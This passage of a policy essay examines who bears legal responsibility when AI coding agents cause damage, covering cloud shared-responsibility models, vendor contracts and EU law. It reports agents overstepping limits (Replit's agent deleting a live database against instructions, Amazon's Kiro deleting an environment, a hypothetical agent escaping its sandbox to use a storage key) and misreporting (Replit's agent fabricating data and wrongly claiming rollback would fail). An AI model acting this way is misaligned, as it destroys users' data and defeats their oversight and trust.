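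After the attack, OpenAI and other technology leaders published a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leadership. LASST argues that OpenAI is unfairly pushing the cost of its own unsafe decisions onto everyone else. The letter's advice is still good, because criminals will have similar models soon. But Hugging Face had no say in the July test and got no benefit from it, so OpenAI should pay for the damage its agents did there.

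## Who is responsible when a customer ran the agent?

OpenAI couldn't blame a customer for the July attack, but most agents work for customers. The developer supplies the model, and often the harness and the sandbox too, while the customer decides what the agent can reach and which limits to keep. If the agent does damage, each side can blame something the other controlled. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes the usual argument, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the team that built the application blames the model's limitations.

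### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud companies faced a similar problem when businesses moved their software onto rented servers. They adopted the shared-responsibility model, which assigns each security task to whoever controls that part of the system. Rapid7, a security company, explains that Amazon Web Services (AWS) is responsible for security "of" the cloud, such as protecting the infrastructure. Its customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as managing encryption and deciding who has access.

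The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a bare server has to install the operating system's security fixes itself, whereas the provider of finished online software manages almost everything. But the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and identities, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. An agent's credentials are among these, so the web shop would be responsible for which credentials it gives its coding agent.

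Microsoft has extended the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing a product into three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model and filters harmful inputs and outputs, the application layer connects the AI model to data and other software, and the usage layer covers user behavior, access controls and monitoring. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for securing it. Microsoft advises companies to start with ready-made products, which leave them the least to secure.

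Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) proposes that vendors of AI browsers, copilots and similar products should have to enforce sandboxing and permissions, while customers should have to vet extensions and manage integrations. A company that builds its own agent on someone else's model would be responsible for the design of the whole system. Under this proposal, the web shop could rely on the vendor's sandbox if it bought a finished coding agent, but would have to provide a sandbox if it built the agent itself.

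### Why agents fit the model badly

SoftwareOne (2026) argues that the cloud model works because everyone knows who is responsible for what. The provider patches the hypervisor, and the customer manages access to the application. Companies settled this division after years of disputes and some expensive breaches, and they have had much less time to settle it for agents.

Agents are also harder for customers to check than rented servers. A customer that accidentally leaves a database open to the internet can find the wrong setting and correct it, but no setting shows whether a model will look for a workaround when a command fails. The customer doesn't have the training records that might reveal such a tendency.

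The gap between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest Claude models in Anthropic's Siren study suggests that a customer could greatly reduce its risk by switching models, without changing any permissions. An update to a worse-behaved model could raise the risk just as easily.

A fair division would make the customer responsible for what the agent can reach, and the supplier responsible for behavior that a reasonable customer wouldn't expect. The supplier should also have to warn customers about the agent's bad tendencies, because it can compare the agent's behavior across many customers. This division is hard to apply because most accidents need both excessive access and a bad decision by the agent, as happened at Replit and apparently at AWS.

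### Replit took the blame

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent ignored explicit instructions not to change any code, deleted the live production database and fabricated data, according to the OECD's incident record, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The record describes the data loss as permanent, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The agent had told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work.

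Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. Replit also started automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began building a mode that lets the agent plan changes but not make them.

Masad was right to accept the blame. Replit supplied both the agent and the environment, and its product let the agent alter live data during development work. Lemkin could have been more cautious about experimenting on a live database, but he had clearly told the agent to stop making changes, and the product did not enforce that instruction.

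### Amazon blamed the user

Amazon took the opposite position on an AWS outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and that the outage mainly affected China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and that AWS didn't require a second person to review their changes.

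Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argues that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the outage affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

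Amazon has a point about permissions, because Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment without the authority to do so. But in its statement, Amazon didn't address whether Kiro chose to delete it. If the newspaper's account is correct, that choice was also a cause, because a competent engineer with the same access would probably have found a less drastic way to make the changes. Amazon also had a commercial reason to play down Kiro's role, since it sells the agent and, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, has pushed its own engineers to use it.

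In both cases, the party that set the agent's access took the blame, so the two companies' positions are more consistent than they look. Replit's product gave the agent access to the live database, while Amazon's engineers, acting as Kiro's users, apparently set the permissions themselves. By the same principle, a supplier shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by shipping a product with excessive access and leaving customers to reduce it.

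### What customers agree to

Who has to pay depends first on the contract between the supplier and the business customer, not on any public apology, and the standard terms favour the supplier.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions taken on their behalf by what the company calls "dots and related agentic features". Users must also set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and provide oversight that suits the possible consequences. OpenAI added this section on 30 September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

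Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. A May 2026 version of AWS's terms makes customers solely liable for payments their agents make through its payment service, and requires them to test and monitor that use and add suitable safeguards. In October, Google Cloud extended its list of prohibited uses to cover AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

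An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover claims against its customer, and the ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS cover only intellectual property claims. The supplier may have to defend the web shop in court if the coding agent copies someone's copyrighted program into the checkout page, but not if the agent breaks into someone's server.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's responsibility | Actions that agents take on the user's behalf | All activity under the account | Payments by agents using its payment service |
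| Claims against customers that the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, for listed services including paid versions of Kiro |
| Does the customer lose that cover by not using safety features? | Yes, if the features are relevant | No specific rule | Yes, if it doesn't enable available filters and tools |
| Cap on the supplier's other liability | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, or at most $1,000 for beta services | Set in AWS's main customer agreement |

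The caps can be far smaller than the damage. Suppose the web shop pays $500 a month for its agent, which then deletes the order records and costs the shop $200,000 in sales. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit the shop's claim to $6,000. The shop might not get even that, because Anthropic's terms also exclude lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 also excluded lost profits, except where OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had deliberately done wrong. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that a version from August 2026 kept the exclusion.

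Customers also indemnify suppliers. Anthropic's customers must cover claims against the company that relate to their use of its services in breach of its usage policy. If an agent hacks a stranger without being asked, Anthropic and the customer could dispute whether the customer "used" it in breach of the policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was broader, covering any claim related to an application the customer had built. A shop that built a support agent on OpenAI's model might therefore have to pay for an attack that the model's training had made more likely.

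Customers can reasonably be held responsible for permissions they chose, but it is much harder to justify making them bear nearly all the risk of a model they can't inspect. Large companies may negotiate better terms, while a small web shop has to accept the standard contract or buy elsewhere. The contract doesn't stop third parties from suing the provider or the customer.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

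Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers are in Article 26, which covers only high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

A deployer of such a system has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It has to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It also has to report serious incidents. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

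The web shop's coding agent almost certainly isn't a high-risk system, so switching off the sandbox or giving the agent all the shop's passwords wouldn't breach Article 26. But if the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, switching off a sandbox that the provider's instructions require would breach the article. If the shop itself turned a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool, it could count as the provider under the law and take on much heavier duties.

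The high-risk duties in the original act were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The original act also requires all deployers, whatever the level of risk, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, a duty the Commission also proposed softening.

Even where Article 26 applies, it doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims therefore have to rely on data-protection law, national liability law or the EU's new rules on defective products.

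### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products from that day outside both the old rules and the new ones. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to "after 8 December".

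Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). This could cause disputes over agents already on sale. Replacing an agent's model with a far more capable one might count as a substantial modification if it increases the risk in a way the maker hadn't originally foreseen.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

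Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how it will interact with other products. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A sandbox fits that description well, although a supplier could argue that the relevant product is the whole coding agent, which has a different purpose.

Makers are usually not liable for a defect that probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the cause is software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary security update. A supplier that can update its agent every week can therefore still be liable for defects that arise after the sale.

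An ordinary person would find it very hard to prove a defect in a model. The directive helps by requiring companies to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and courts presume a defect if a company doesn't comply. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

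The main weakness is that only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

The web shop therefore couldn't claim for its order records. Data theft isn't on the list either, so a person whose details leaked would need to show some other covered harm, such as psychological injury.

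A user's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation. Someone who switches off an agent's sandbox at home and loses family photos might get nothing, even if the agent was defective. But a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. If a business switches off the sandbox and its customers lose their photos, the business is a third party to their claim, so the maker could still owe them the full amount. A supplier's contract can't limit that liability.

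### One breach under three sets of facts

Suppose the web shop is in the EU and prints customers' photos on mugs. It buys a finished coding agent that went on sale after the new rules took effect. While working on the checkout bug, the agent deletes the shop's online storage, including its order records and some customer photos that nobody can recover. The agent used the programmer's storage key, and responsibility depends on how it got that key.

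**The product's sandbox was flawed.** The programmer left the sandbox on and kept the key outside it, but the agent escaped through a flaw and found the key. The supplier should bear most of the responsibility, since the shop used the product properly and had no practical way to find the flaw. Customers could claim for their photos under the directive. The shop's claim would be much weaker, because the directive excludes its business records and the contract caps what it can recover.

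The supplier could argue that all software has flaws, so people aren't entitled to expect a perfect sandbox. Pillar Security's success against Cursor and three other coding agents gives that argument some support. The supplier might also rely on a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use if the supplier's own agent had found the flaw while fixing a checkout page. The shop would bear part of the blame if it had ignored a security update for weeks.

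**The customer switched the sandbox off.** The programmer did this to run Docker, which didn't work inside the sandbox, and the agent then found the key in an ordinary folder. The main responsibility now most plausibly falls on the shop, because it removed a working protection and left the key within reach. Its customers could claim under the GDPR, which requires the shop to keep their personal data secure, or for ordinary negligence.

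The supplier might still share responsibility. It offered the setting, so it could foresee that people would use it, especially if common tools didn't work without it. A court would probably consider how clearly the supplier warned the programmer. A name like Codex's "danger-full-access" is a fairly clear warning. If the sandbox had been off by default, as in Claude Code on a laptop, the shop would have a better excuse.

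The hardest question is whether the agent itself was defective, regardless of the missing sandbox. Fixing a checkout page doesn't require deleting a photo archive, so customers could argue that a safe agent wouldn't do so whatever its settings. If a court agreed, the supplier would owe them full compensation despite the shop's decision. The supplier could then try to recover some of the money from the shop under their contract or national law.

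**The customer granted excessive credentials.** The sandbox was on and worked as designed, but the programmer gave the agent a key with full control over the storage when the task needed no access to it. Here too, the shop should bear most of the responsibility. Every version of the shared-responsibility model makes the customer responsible for access, and Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage uses the same reasoning. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that a mistake can do far more damage once an agent has access to data, tools and outside systems.

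The shop has a stronger case if the product gave it little choice. A supplier whose storage connection works only with a full-control key has effectively set the permission itself, much as Replit did. The shop's case is also stronger if the programmer told the agent not to touch the storage, because a customer can reasonably expect an agent to obey a direct prohibition. It would still be careless, though, to give the agent a full-control key and rely on that instruction alone.

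Whether the agent disobeyed an instruction or misunderstood a vague one would then matter a lot. The supplier may hold the most complete record of the session, and the shop, as a business, couldn't use the directive's disclosure rules for its own losses. The shop would be wise to keep its own logs of what it told the agent and which credentials it provided.
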